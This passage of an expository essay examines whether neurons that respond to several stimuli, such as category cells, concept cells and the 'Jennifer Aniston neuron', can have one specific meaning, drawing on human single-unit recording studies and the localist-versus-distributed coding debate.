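# Whether a neuron that responds to several stimuli can have one specific meaning: the ambiguous-response objection to category cells

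## Category cells, concept cells and how single neurons are tested

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and many neurons in the brain's visual and memory regions fire extra spikes when a person or an animal sees certain things. Neuroscientists tend to name such a neuron after whatever makes it fire. For example, a neuron that fires to pictures of many different faces is called a "face cell". Neurons that fire to pictures of a particular person are named the same way, and the best-known example is the "Jennifer Aniston neuron". These names imply that the firing of a single cell stands for faces, or for Aniston. Critics object that the same cell may also fire to things unrelated to its name, including things that no experimenter happened to show, and that its firing is then ambiguous.

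This question stems from an older disagreement about whether the brain stores knowledge in individual cells or only in patterns across many of them. Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what makes a mental state about one thing rather than another, as do researchers who try to label single units in artificial neural networks.

### How an experimenter finds out what a neuron responds to

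Almost all the human evidence comes from people with epilepsy. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of patients, according to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014). Surgeons can help some of these patients by removing the tissue where the seizures start. When scans and scalp recordings do not locate that tissue, surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain for a few days to a couple of weeks. Each electrode contains a bundle of 40-micrometre-wide wires that extend a few millimetres beyond its tip and pick up the spikes of nearby cells. Many of these electrodes go into the medial temporal lobe, a memory-related region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Doctors choose the positions on clinical grounds, so experimenters can record only the neurons that happen to be near the wires.

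One wire usually picks up several neurons, so software sorts the spikes by shape, on the assumption that spikes of the same shape come from the same cell. In a 16-minute recording from one hippocampal wire, Rey and colleagues counted 17,439 spikes and sorted them into five clusters. A cluster with 4% of the spikes came from a neuron that fired strongly to a picture of Vladimir Putin, and a cluster with 1% came from a neuron that fired to the Taj Mahal. Without the sorting, the other cells' spikes hid the response to the Taj Mahal. When the software cannot separate the cells, experimenters call the result a "multi-unit". Rey and colleagues show one that responded to both a picture of the patient and one of his daughter. A multi-unit that responds to two things may be two neurons that each respond to one of them, so a count of ambiguous neurons should exclude such cases.

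In a screening session of about half an hour, the patient views roughly a hundred pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals, relatives and friends on a laptop. The pictures appear in scrambled order, six times each, for one second at a time. The patient presses a key to report whether each picture contained a person, a task meant only to keep the patient attentive. For every neuron and every picture, the experimenter counts the spikes in a short window after the picture appears, compares the count with the neuron's baseline (its firing before the picture comes on) and applies a threshold to decide whether the picture reliably makes the neuron fire above baseline. A picture that does is an *effective stimulus* for that neuron. Researchers name the neuron after what its effective stimuli have in common. In *A theory of the brain*, Asim Roy, an information-systems researcher and the most insistent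 defender of single-cell meaning, calls this kind of interpretation a tradition in neurophysiology. His first example is the place cell, a hippocampal neuron that fires when an animal is in a specific location.

### Category cells

A *category cell* is a neuron that fires to varied members of one category and not to the other things tested. Gabriel Kreiman, Christof Koch and Itzhak Fried published the standard human study in 2000. They recorded 427 single neurons in the hippocampus, the entorhinal cortex next to it and the amygdala while patients looked at pictures from several categories, including faces, houses, natural scenes, famous people and animals. They found that 14% of the neurons responded selectively by category. They also tried to work out which category a patient was looking at from the firing rate of individual neurons. The mean probability of error was 0.24, so even a selective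 cell could be misleading on a single showing. Kreiman's doctoral thesis, *On the neuronal activity in the human brain during visual recognition* (2002), drew on more than a thousand neurons and reported that some preferred whole categories, while others responded to only one or a few pictures.

The statistical test for a category cell is weaker than the name suggests. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* describes an established version, applied to 50 categories of objects. An analysis of variance first checks whether a neuron's average firing differs between categories by more than the scatter within categories would explain. If it does, the neuron counts as selective for every category that drives it at least 1.5 standard deviations above its baseline. In that study 121 neurons (13.84%) qualified, which is close to the figure from 2000, though the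 match means little because the categories differ so much. A neuron can qualify for several categories, and it need not fire to every member of a category, since a strong response to a few faces can raise the average for the whole category. Other studies test the response to each picture separately. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* reports that 785 of 4,917 units recorded in 25 patients responded to at least one of 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories.

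### Concept cells

A *concept cell* is much more selective than a category cell. It responds to one person, place or object, across different pictures and even to the name. The standard study is *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, by Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005). They showed eight patients an average of 94 pictures, noted which ones made at least one neuron respond, and a few hours later showed three to eight new versions of each of those. A neuron counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded its baseline average by five standard deviations.

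This study reported the Jennifer Aniston neuron. The patient saw 87 pictures, including seven of Aniston alone. The cell fired an average of 0.02 spikes before the pictures appeared, so the threshold of five standard deviations above baseline was only 0.82 spikes, and the two-spike minimum was the stricter criterion. The cell responded to all seven pictures of Aniston alone, but not to pictures of other actors, buildings or animals, or to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt.

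To check that a unit responded to a person, rather than to a few photographs by chance, Quian Quiroga and colleagues lowered the response threshold step by step and tracked the share of that person's pictures that passed and the share of all other pictures that passed. When the first share is plotted against the second, the area under the curve is 1 if every picture of the person passes before any other picture does, and about 0.5 if the unit's responses are unrelated to the person. The Aniston unit's area was 1.00. They called a unit *invariant* only if its area was larger than the areas for 99 randomly chosen sets containing the same number of pictures.

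Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 passed the invariance test, about one in twenty of all units recorded. Thirty-eight of the 51 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to items of food. Only eight of the 132 responsive units fired both to an individual and to that individual's written name, although names were tested in 18 of the 21 sessions. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object, and six of those eight were multi-units. The researchers' definition of invariance requires only that a unit respond "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely" to one individual or object, and they did not claim that any of their neurons coded for a single thing uniquely.

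Valdez, Papesh and colleagues report less selective responses in *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*. They showed patients each view of an object only six times in a single session, and they describe the responses as notably distributed, in contrast to earlier studies with more repetitions.

Whether a neuron counts as responding also depends on the threshold. Quian Quiroga and colleagues used five standard deviations, Rey and colleagues used four and added two further tests, and the category-cell procedure above used 1.5. The Aniston neuron fired to some other pictures "only very weakly", and under a strict threshold such weak firing counts as no response. So a report that a neuron responded to nothing else means that nothing else in the set produced firing above the threshold.

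### Grandmother cells

The neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" around 1969, in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, reprints the story he told. A fictitious Russian neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in the flesh, upside down or in caricature. He destroys all of them in Portnoy, the mother-haunted hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy wakes up remembering the blintzes and the screaming but not who cooked or who screamed, and the surgeon moves on to grandmothers. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had proposed much the same thing in earnest in 1967. He predicted single neurons for faces, hands, emotional expressions and places, and named them "gnostic" neurons. Gross considers them virtually identical to grandmother cells. Barwich (2019),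 in *The Value of Failure in Science*, thinks the two ideas should stay apart, and complains that nobody settled whether a grandmother cell was supposed to respond to *my* grandmother or to *a* grandmother. (Lettvin's joke has it both ways: the cells respond to any mother, yet Portnoy loses only his own.)

Here "grandmother cell" means a hypothetical neuron that represents one complex familiar thing and nothing else. People often take the term to imply that the brain has only one such neuron for each thing, so that losing the neuron would mean losing the concept. Neither Lettvin, with his 18,000 neurons, nor Gross meant that. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than a million of the roughly billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe take part in representing any given concept. Even if the true number is close to a million, each of those neurons could in principle have that concept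 as its only meaning. The ambiguity objection is about how many meanings one neuron has, not how many neurons share a meaning.

### Localist and distributed representation

The theoretical dispute depends on two definitions. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart set out the first in the 1980s, while building early neural-network models of the mind. Roy (2017) summarises it in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*. In a *distributed representation*, a pattern of activity over several neurons represents each concept, and each neuron takes part in representing more than one concept. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 fire together for a grandmother, 2 and 3 for the postman, and 1 and 3 for the dog. An observer who sees only that neuron 2 is firing cannot tell the grandmother from the postman, but can do so by also checking neuron 1. This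 scheme is attractive because it can represent many concepts with few neurons. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, whereas ten neurons that each stand for one thing can represent only ten things.

In a *localist representation*, an observer can interpret a single unit by itself, as standing for one thing. Its two main defenders define it differently. Under the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's 2009 definition, quoted in Roy's *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013), a localist unit stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing any other. Roy also writes that a localist neuron represents a single concept, but his requirement is weaker. He holds that the only fundamental difference between localist and distributed representation is whether a unit has "meaning and interpretation" by itself.

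Roy counts a neuron in the primary visual cortex that fires to lines at one angle as localist, because an observer can say what its firing indicates without consulting other neurons. He finds localist cells as far down as the retina. The same neuron fails Bowers's definition for two reasons. A line at one angle is hardly a familiar thing in the way that a word or a face is, and the neuron presumably helps to represent every object that has an edge at that angle. Roy reads Bowers as talking about grandmother cells, which Roy treats as a special case of localist cells. A critic of Bowers only has to show that a neuron helps to represent some second thing, while a critic of Roy has the much harder task of showing that nobody can interpret the neuron's firing without looking at its neighbours.

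Under either definition, a cell can respond to many pictures and still qualify. A category cell for faces should fire to old faces, young faces and drawings of faces, and a concept cell for a person should fire to that person in any clothes. One of the multi-units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded responded to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. Because the patient took both buildings for the Sydney Opera House, the researchers counted them as one landmark. The objection has force only when the stimuli that drive a neuron have no evident connection with one another.

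The *sparseness* of a neuron, written *a*, is the fraction of stimuli in a stated set to which it responds. A code is sparse when this fraction is low and dense when it is high. The responsive units recorded by Quian Quiroga and colleagues responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures, so their average *a* was 0.028. Including the 861 units that responded to no pictures lowers the average to below 0.4%.

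A sparse code can still be many-to-many. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that each medial temporal neuron helps to encode between 50 and 150 individuals or objects, and they treat the figure as an upper bound. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch estimate that a typical person remembers no more than 10,000 concepts. A neuron that helped to encode 150 of those would have an *a* of 0.015, which is sparse, but it would still encode 149 more concepts than Bowers's definition allows. Roy, in his 2017 article, argues that only dense codes should be called "distributed", because some of the idea's original proponents held that only dense codes can generalise. He concludes that there is no evidence for distributed representation in the brain. But the two-clause definition he quotes does not mention density, and his conclusion follows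 only if one adds that requirement.

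## The objection and its premises

In 1992, Young and Yamane reported that one of the 850 neurons they recorded in the temporal lobe fired strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to one other. No other neuron they recorded was so selective. Bowers cited it as evidence that the brain dedicates single cells to single familiar things. In their 2010 reply to him, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland ask what the other 849 neurons were for. A defender of localist coding would naturally answer that they stood for faces outside the set of 27, but then the selective neuron might also respond to faces outside the set. Plaut and McClelland conclude that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to "one thing" without testing it on all possible things.

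Written out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. The neuron responds to several things, or would do so, for all anyone knows, if someone presented them.
2. Those things are unrelated to one another.
3. An observer cannot work out from the neuron's firing which of them is present.
4. A signal has a specific meaning only if an observer can work this out from it.

It follows that the neuron has no specific meaning by itself.

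The "or" in premise 1 allows two arguments of different strength. If experimenters have seen the neuron fire to several unrelated things, the conclusion is that its label is wrong. If the neuron merely might fire to other things, the conclusion is only that the experimenters have not justified the label, which may still be correct. The point about the 849 neurons is of this weaker kind. So is the complaint that nobody has tested the cells exhaustively, which Roy says is often used to dismiss studies of category cells.

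Defenders of single-cell meaning have a reply to each premise. Against premise 1, Roy argues that exhaustive testing is unnecessary, because a neuron in a dense code would respond to so many things that a few varied tests would reveal it. Against premise 2, defenders say that the effective stimuli share one meaning. *A theory of the brain* cites a neuron that fired to the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa but not to other landmarks. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) found in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* that when a medial temporal neuron responds to more than one person or place, these are typically related. Against premise 3, defenders can say that the context, or the activity of other neurons, shows which effective stimulus is present. But a defender who relies on other neurons can no longer claim that the neuron has its meaning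 "by itself".

Bowers and Roy reply to premise 4 in different ways. Bowers holds that a neuron may respond to things it does not code for, and that what it codes for is what matters. Roy's 2017 article takes the meaning of a response, for an outside observer, to be its correlation with whatever collection of stimuli causes it. On that account, the tower neuron has a meaning even if nobody can say which tower the patient saw.

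### What an observer may fail to know

The word "ambiguous" covers several kinds of ignorance, and Young and Yamane's neuron is a good case for separating them. When the neuron fires, the observer may not know *which stimulus occurred*, the face that drives it strongly or the one that drives it weakly. Counting the spikes may help, because the first face produces more of them.

The observer may also not know which property of the stimulus the neuron responds to. Plaut and McClelland point out that it may be some aspect of the face that is distinctive among these 27 but that many other faces share. It might be a heavy brow, for example. Counting spikes cannot rule this out. The experimenter has to alter the face systematically and see which changes abolish the response.

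Finally, nobody knows *what untested stimuli would do*, and the only direct way to find out is to present more of them.

Someone can know which property a unit responds to and still be unable to tell from its activity which stimulus is present. McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 computer model of reading contains a unit for each letter at each position in a word. The unit for an initial T becomes active for both "time" and "take", so its activity doesn't identify the word on the page, even though the model's designers know which property drives the unit and how it would respond to any word. Conversely, a neuron's firing might identify the stimulus without revealing which property drives it. If a neuron fires to only one woman in the world, its firing shows that she is present, but it may be responding to the hat she always wears.

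Premise 4 is therefore open to two readings. If a specific meaning requires that an observer can identify the stimulus, then no face cell has one, because a face cell responds to many faces. Premise 2 is then unnecessary, since it makes no difference whether the faces are related. If a specific meaning requires only that an observer can tell what kind of thing is present, then a face cell has one, and the objection applies only to cells whose effective stimuli have nothing in common. The second reading makes the objection worth arguing about, but the first is much easier to test, and most measurements of firing rates bear on it.

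### How much ambiguity is left

A neuron might always fire to two of 100 equally likely stimuli, a tower and a spider, and never to the other 98. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Identifying one of the 100 stimuli takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. When the neuron fires, an observer can exclude 98 stimuli and needs only one more bit to tell whether the stimulus was the tower or the spider, so the firing supplies 5.64 bits. When the neuron stays silent, the observer can exclude only two stimuli and gains 0.03 bits.

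If the tower is nine times as common as the spider, firing indicates the tower with a probability of 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty falls from one bit to 0.47. If the same person moves to a place where spiders are nine times as common as towers, the same firing indicates a spider with a probability of 0.9, even though the neuron hasn't changed. Ambiguity in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on the environment as well as on the cell. In a screening session every picture appears equally often, so the odds between two effective stimuli are even. A neuron that looks ambiguous under those conditions may still be a good indicator in the patient's daily life, where one stimulus may be much more common than the other.

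This gives the defender only limited help, because anyone who accepts 0.9 as good enough for "tower" has to explain why 0.6 is not, and why the neuron's meaning should change when its owner moves house. Real neurons are also unreliable, and rare errors spread over many stimuli can make a neuron's firing as ambiguous as a second effective stimulus would. Suppose that all 100 stimuli are again equally likely, and that the neuron also fires on 1% of the showings of each of the other 98. The probability that a given burst of firing came from either the tower or the spider then drops to 0.67.

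### Sparsity and perplexity

The neuron in this example responds to only a few things, and they are unrelated. Plaut and McClelland argue that Bowers's classification of distributed codes partly conflates these two properties, and they propose measuring them separately. They define *sparsity* as the fraction of neurons in a population that a given thing activates, and *perplexity* as the degree to which the things that activate one neuron are unrelated. A neuron's response is *multiplex* if the neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things.

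Their sparsity is the proportion of neurons that respond to a given stimulus, whereas the sparseness *a* of a single neuron is the proportion of stimuli it responds to. The two have the same average. In a grid with a row for each neuron, a column for each stimulus and a mark wherever the neuron responds, the average across columns and the average across rows both equal the proportion of all squares that are marked.

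Neither proportion depends on what the marked stimuli have in common. A neuron that responds to two pictures out of 100 has an *a* of 0.02 whether the pictures show two towers or a tower and a spider. A neuron that responds to all 40 animals in a set of 100 pictures has an *a* of 0.4, which is not sparse, but its meaning may still be clear. Evidence that a neuron is very selective therefore does not answer premise 2, which is a claim about perplexity.

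Plaut and McClelland's example of a sparse but multiplex code comes from the rodent hippocampus. A place cell's place field is the patch of an environment in which it fires. In a 2007 review, Leutgeb and Leutgeb described place cells whose fields in two very similar environments did not overlap. This is awkward for Roy's claim that place cells have a meaning by themselves, because an observer can tell where the animal is from such a cell's firing, but only if the observer also knows which environment the animal is in.

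Bowers sorted distributed codes into three types. In dense codes, many units respond, each to unrelated things. In coarse codes, many units respond, each to similar things. In sparse codes, few units respond, each to unrelated things. His list leaves out codes in which few units respond, each to related things. If De Falco and colleagues are right, many human concept cells are of this omitted type. Plaut and McClelland treat all these combinations, and everything between them, as distributed representations.

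In the artificial networks that Plaut and McClelland study, the task a network learns determines the perplexity of its units. A unit adds up weighted inputs, so if it responds to one pattern it tends to respond to similar ones, which keeps perplexity low. That tendency weakens when similar inputs need different outputs, such as different names for two faces that look alike, because the network then needs larger weights to override the similarity. Plaut and McClelland therefore need only deny that a neat set of effective stimuli proves a localist code. They do not have to claim that any particular neuron is multiplex.

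Perplexity is also harder to measure than sparsity, as the word "apparently" in the definition of a multiplex response suggests. Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, describe a unit in the left hippocampus that responded to a Boeing, the inside of an aircraft cabin and the actor Leslie Nielsen. The set looks arbitrary unless one knows that Nielsen had a major role in the 1980 film *Airplane!* To avoid relying on their own ability to find such links, the researchers scored the association between each two stimuli by the number of hits from a web search engine. Pairs that activated the same neuron scored higher than pairs in which only one member activated it. However, the scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the patients' own associations, so they are a crude guide to what a particular patient associates with what.

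### Separating effective stimuli by firing rate

So far the neuron has been either firing or silent. But if it fired at 60 spikes a second for the tower and 20 for the spider, an observer could tell them apart by counting spikes. Premise 3 would then be false, no matter how unrelated towers and spiders are.

Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual region that projects directly to the medial temporal lobe, do grade their firing in this way. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, showed macaques 23 faces and 45 other images, mostly natural scenes. They chose neurons that responded more than twice as strongly to the best face as to the best non-face. A neuron with graded responses has no clean count of effective stimuli, so they computed *a* as the square of the mean firing rate divided by the mean of the squared rates:

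a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)

Here rᵢ is the firing rate to stimulus i, and n is the number of stimuli. For a neuron that is either silent or firing at one fixed rate, the formula gives the fraction of stimuli that make it fire. A cell that fired to only one of the 68 images would score 0.015. The recorded neurons averaged 0.65, or 0.33 after Rolls and Tovee subtracted each neuron's firing rate without a stimulus.

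These neurons respond to many faces, but at different rates. Rolls, Treves and colleagues (1997), in *Information in the Neuronal Representation of Individual Stimuli*, measured how much an observer could learn from the rates. They analysed 14 face-selective neurons from one monkey, showing each stimulus eight to ten times and counting spikes between 100 and 600 milliseconds after the image appeared. One neuron's firing carried 2.2, 2.0 and 1.5 bits about the three faces it responded to most strongly. Identifying one of 20 equally likely faces takes 4.3 bits, so 2.2 bits is roughly enough to narrow 20 faces down to four or five. The neuron carried little information about any face it responded to at close to its average rate.

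The information averaged only 0.36 bits over all 20 faces and all 14 neurons, but this average is a misleading measure of specificity. A perfect grandmother cell, firing always and only to one of the 20 faces, would carry 4.3 bits when it fired and almost nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.29 bits. The graded neurons had a higher average because they carried a little information about many faces.

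Another of the 14 neurons fired fast to 19 of the 20 faces and did not respond to the other. It carried 3.1 bits of information about that face and at most half a bit about any of the others. Someone who named the neuron after the stimuli that excite it would call it a face cell, even though the face it told most about was the one that did not excite it. Rolls and colleagues add that whether the neurons receiving these signals can use a below-average firing rate is a separate question.

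The figures also depend on the set of stimuli. The neuron with the three best faces fired at an average of 54 spikes a second to the 20 faces but only 31 to all 65 stimuli. A burst at 54 spikes a second is therefore good evidence that the image is a face rather than a landscape, but weak evidence of which face it is. For these cells, premise 3 is true if it means that an observer cannot identify the face from one neuron, but false if it means that the firing carries no information about which face is present.

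Recordings from the human medial temporal lobe give premise 3 stronger support. Researchers usually show each picture six times, which is too few to compare one response with another. In the 2018 study, Rey and colleagues therefore first found pictures that activated a neuron, then showed about 15 pictures between 25 and 35 times each. They ran 21 sessions with six patients in London. Of 81 responsive units, 37 responded to more than one picture, which gave 208 pairs of pictures that activated the same unit. Spike shape differed in only five of these pairs, so the double responses generally did not come from two cells mistaken for one.

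To compare two responses, the researchers shuffled the labels of the showings many times and checked whether the real difference in spike count was larger than the shuffled differences. It was significantly larger in 14% of pairs, and the delay before the neuron began to fire differed in 19%. A program that tried to identify the effective stimulus from the spike count on a single showing did better than chance for only eight of the 37 units.

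Failing to find a difference does not prove that two responses are equal, but the estimates of the difference had stabilized by about 18 showings, so more data would probably not have changed them much. A more serious weakness is that a neuron with many effective stimuli contributes many pairs. The seven units that responded to five or more pictures account for about two thirds of the pairs (138 of 208). The decoding result is better evidence because it counts each unit once, and it supports the same conclusion.

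Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, asked whether a neuron responds equally to different presentations of the same person. In 16 sessions with six patients in Buenos Aires, they presented three photographs of each person, the written name and the name in a synthetic voice, 30 times each. Of 450 units, 35 responded, and seven of those responded to more than one person or thing. When two photographs of the same person both evoked a response, its strength differed in 20% of pairs. Responses to photographs and names differed more often, in 35% of pairs with a written name and 37% of pairs with a spoken name.

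The code was nearly binary. Most effective stimuli drove a neuron to about its maximum, and most others left it at baseline. A decoding analysis gave much the same result without using a high response threshold, which could make the code look binary by excluding intermediate responses. The analysis could tell the individual effective stimuli apart in only seven of the 35 units, whereas a decoder that only had to separate a person who drove the neuron from one who did not succeeded in 33.

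The most telling result for premise 3 comes from comparing the two studies. Response strength differed in 20% of pairs of photographs of one person and in 14% of pairs of different effective stimuli, such as the Boeing and Leslie Nielsen, but the gap is not statistically significant. Response strength therefore distinguishes two things that activate the same neuron no better than it distinguishes two photographs of one thing. Timing is slightly more informative, since the response delay differed in 19% of the pairs of different things and in 9% of the pairs of photographs.

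But premises 2 and 3 together require effective stimuli that are both unrelated and indistinguishable, and the neurons that best satisfy one condition are somewhat less likely to satisfy the other. In the 2018 data, effective stimuli with a weaker association tended to produce more different responses, though the correlation between association and difference in response strength was only −0.2. In six of the eight units whose effective stimuli the decoder could tell apart, those stimuli were not associated with one another. Because the tendency is weak, it only narrows the objection.

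How recently the neuron began responding to its second stimulus also matters. Rey and colleagues compare their 2018 results with an experiment by Ison and others, in which patients learned new pairings while the electrodes were recording. Neurons that had fired to one member of a pair began to fire to the other, but usually less strongly. The strength differed in 71% of cases, compared with 10% for well-established associations. An observer could therefore often have told the two stimuli apart from the neuron's response just after the patient had learned to connect them, but usually not once the association was old.

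The contrast with the inferior temporal cortex may partly reflect how little these cells fire. In *Cortical coding*, Rolls gives a typical peak of 10 to 15 spikes a second for a hippocampal neuron, whereas rates of 100 are common in the inferior temporal cortex. A neuron that fires only a few spikes cannot reliably signal many different levels of response. Low rates cannot be the whole explanation, because Rolls also reports graded firing in macaque hippocampal cells that respond when the animal looks at particular parts of a room. Those cells had an average *a* of 0.34 over 64 locations. Locations on a wall vary continuously, unlike people and landmarks, so the difference may lie in the stimuli as much as in the species.

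## When several effective stimuli share one meaning

A face cell can respond to many faces without being ambiguous. Defenders of single-cell meaning answer premise 2 by extending this point to effective stimuli that seem less related. They argue that the stimuli belong to one category, that the person has learned to associate them, or that they share a part that an observer misses by describing them at the wrong level.

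### A shared category

*A theory of the brain* cites two neurons whose effective stimuli look like small categories. Quian Quiroga and others recorded one in the parahippocampal cortex, part of the medial temporal lobe, and it fired to the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) reported the other in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*. It fired to a spider and a snake but not to other animals.

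Anyone might have listed "tower" as a class before the experiment. Spiders and snakes are a less obvious pair, since a spider is more closely related to a crab than to a snake, but many people fear both. A region that includes the amygdala might well group things by the reaction they provoke. If this neuron responds to feared animals, though, it should also respond to a shark or a snarling dog. The tower label has a similar weakness, because "tall European landmark" would fit the responses equally well if the other landmarks in the set included no towers.

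The category also has to be the patient's own. Quian Quiroga and colleagues report that one patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and that a multi-unit in this patient fired to both buildings. It also fired to the written words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower". A likeness between the buildings cannot explain the response to the name.

In an extreme form of this reply, Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli to which each medial temporal neuron is thought to respond might all show the same person. Plaut and McClelland rule this out with arithmetic. The estimate comes from a sparseness *a* of between 0.2% and 1%, measured over distinct stimuli. If each neuron responded to exactly one thing out of U possible things, *a* would equal 1/U, so U could be at most 1/0.002, or 500. People know far more than 500 people, places and objects. For someone who knows 10,000,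 the same range of *a* means that each neuron would respond to between 20 and 100 different things. So the defender needs a meaning that covers many different things, rather than many views of one thing.

### A learned association

In his 2013 article, Roy quotes a description of a neuron in the left anterior hippocampus that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also fired, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The neuron was one of more than 750 studied in seven people. According to National Geographic's *Your brain on Oprah and Saddam*, the response to Goldberg meant that overlapping sets of cells in that patient's brain encoded the two women.

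Winfrey and Goldberg are both Black American women who have hosted television programmes and acted in the 1985 film *The Color Purple*. A response to both women might therefore reflect a category, a resemblance or a memory of the film. A neuron in the piriform cortex, which receives signals about smells, is just as hard to interpret. It responded to the smell of liquorice, a picture of liquorice and the word, and also to the smell of anise. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* notes that liquorice sweets often contain anise. The neuron may have responded to an ingredient common to both smells or to a connection the patient had learned.

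Single cases like these cannot show whether neurons tend to respond to associated things or whether researchers remember the striking examples. De Falco and colleagues therefore asked 12 patients, after 24 recording sessions, to rate from 0 to 10 how closely 10 to 15 of the pictures were related to one another. Some of these pictures had driven a neuron and some had not. For each neuron with several effective stimuli, they compared the average rating of pairs in which both pictures drove the neuron with the average for pairs in which only one did.

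One hippocampal neuron responded to three of the patient's relatives and to two celebrities. The patient rated the relatives as related to one another, and both celebrities as related to the same relative. Pairs of effective stimuli scored 0.89 standard deviations above the patient's average rating, while pairs with only one effective stimulus scored 0.12 above it. The difference was significant across the 19 single neurons that De Falco and colleagues could test. Multi-units showed the same tendency, but it was not significant.

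No patient could rate the thousands of possible pairs in a full session, so the researchers used search-engine scores for 99 sessions with 49 patients. Rey and colleagues also used this kind of score in 2018. Across 129 single neurons, effective stimuli of the same neuron again scored higher, but the gap was smaller than with the patients' own ratings. This would be expected if the neurons follow a person's private associations, because search-engine scores reflect only public ones.

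De Falco and colleagues then tested other explanations. Three measures of visual similarity between the pictures produced significantly smaller gaps than the web scores did. Fame could not explain the result either, because pairs of effective stimuli were no more famous than other pairs. When a neuron fired to two actors, they compared that pair only with other pairs of actors. The gap remained, so these neurons were not just responding to a broad category such as "actor".

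These results show a difference between averages, which doesn't mean that any given pair of effective stimuli is closely related. De Falco and colleagues also estimated that a neuron that fires to one picture has about a 4% chance of firing to a second if the two are strongly associated, and about a 1% chance if they are weakly associated. Suppose that, of the other 99 pictures in a set, five are strongly associated with the first and 94 weakly. A neuron that fires to the first picture would then produce, on average, 0.2 further responses to strong associates and 0.94 to weak ones, so only about one second response in six would involve a strong associate. The calculation is rough, partly because some pairs that seem unrelated based on search-engine results are related for the patient. Still, most second responses can occur without a strong association to explain them, even if such an association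 makes a second response four times as likely.

The 4% figure also makes such a neuron hard to label. A neuron that stood for "my family" should fire to the whole family, but the hippocampal neuron did not respond to one relative whose picture the patient saw. Another neuron fired to two of the researchers working with the patient but not to a third. If neurons do not respond to about 96% of the strong associates of their effective stimuli, a label that names the whole group of associates will usually predict responses that do not occur.

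Experimenters can create associations instead of looking for existing ones. Roy's 2017 article describes monkeys that learned to associate a tone with a colour over a gap of ten seconds. Some cells in their prefrontal cortex responded selectively to a tone, and most of these also responded to the colour that the task paired with it. Roy offers the cells as evidence that a single neuron can represent something regardless of which sense detects it. That description fits the Winfrey neuron better, because a tone and the colour that follows it are two different things. Winfrey's name resembles her face no more than the tone resembles the colour, but the name refers to her, so the neuron responds to one woman in two forms.

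In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) taught 14 patients new associations over 25 sessions. They used a screening session to choose pairs of a person or animal and a landmark, where at least one neuron fired to one but not the other. They then made composite photographs showing the person or animal in front of the landmark. Patients repeatedly saw the composites and the separate pictures, and had to report who had been where. They learned each pair after an average of 2.9 trials.

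One hippocampal neuron fired at 13.1 spikes a second to a member of the patient's family and at 3.6, about its baseline rate, to the Eiffel Tower. The patient learned the pairing after seeing a single composite picture of the two, and the neuron then fired at an average of 7.6 spikes a second to the tower alone. Its average response to the other landmarks fell from 5.3 to 3.8, so growing familiarity with the pictures cannot explain the change. The effect also occurred in the other direction, when a multi-unit that fired to the White House began to fire to the volleyball player Kerri Walsh after the patient learned to associate her with it.

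Ison and colleagues recorded 613 units. Fifty-one responded to a picture before learning, and 21 of these (41%) began responding to the paired picture as well after learning. The experimenters chose the pairs in advance, so they could not have looked for a link after seeing which pictures each unit responded to. This is the best evidence that at least some neurons respond to two unlike things because the person connects them.

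It is weaker evidence that the two things have become one meaning. The hippocampal neuron fired at 9.4 spikes a second to the relative alone and at 7.8 to the composite picture of the relative's visit to the tower, practically the same as to the tower alone. If the neuron had come to stand for that visit, the composite should have driven it best. This is only one neuron, but the results for the whole group of 21 units point the same way, because learning made their firing more ambiguous. A program that used their firing to tell the two members of a pair apart was right 72% of the time before learning and 56% afterwards, when guessing would give 50%.

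The defender could reply that the tower merely reminded the patient of the relative, and that the neuron was still responding to the thought of the relative. If so, the response to the tower should come later than the response to the relative's picture. Ison and colleagues found that eight of the 21 units responded significantly later to the newly paired picture, so these eight may have kept a single meaning. The other 13 showed no significant difference in delay and seem to have responded to the new picture directly.

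De Falco and colleagues also reject reminding as an explanation for long-established associations. The responses in their study began after 253 milliseconds on average, compared with 409 milliseconds in an earlier experiment in which patients recalled a picture from a cue. That comparison is less convincing, because the delays in the earlier experiment varied widely (standard deviation 291 milliseconds) and an old association may come to mind faster than a picture that someone has to recall on request.

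### A different level of description

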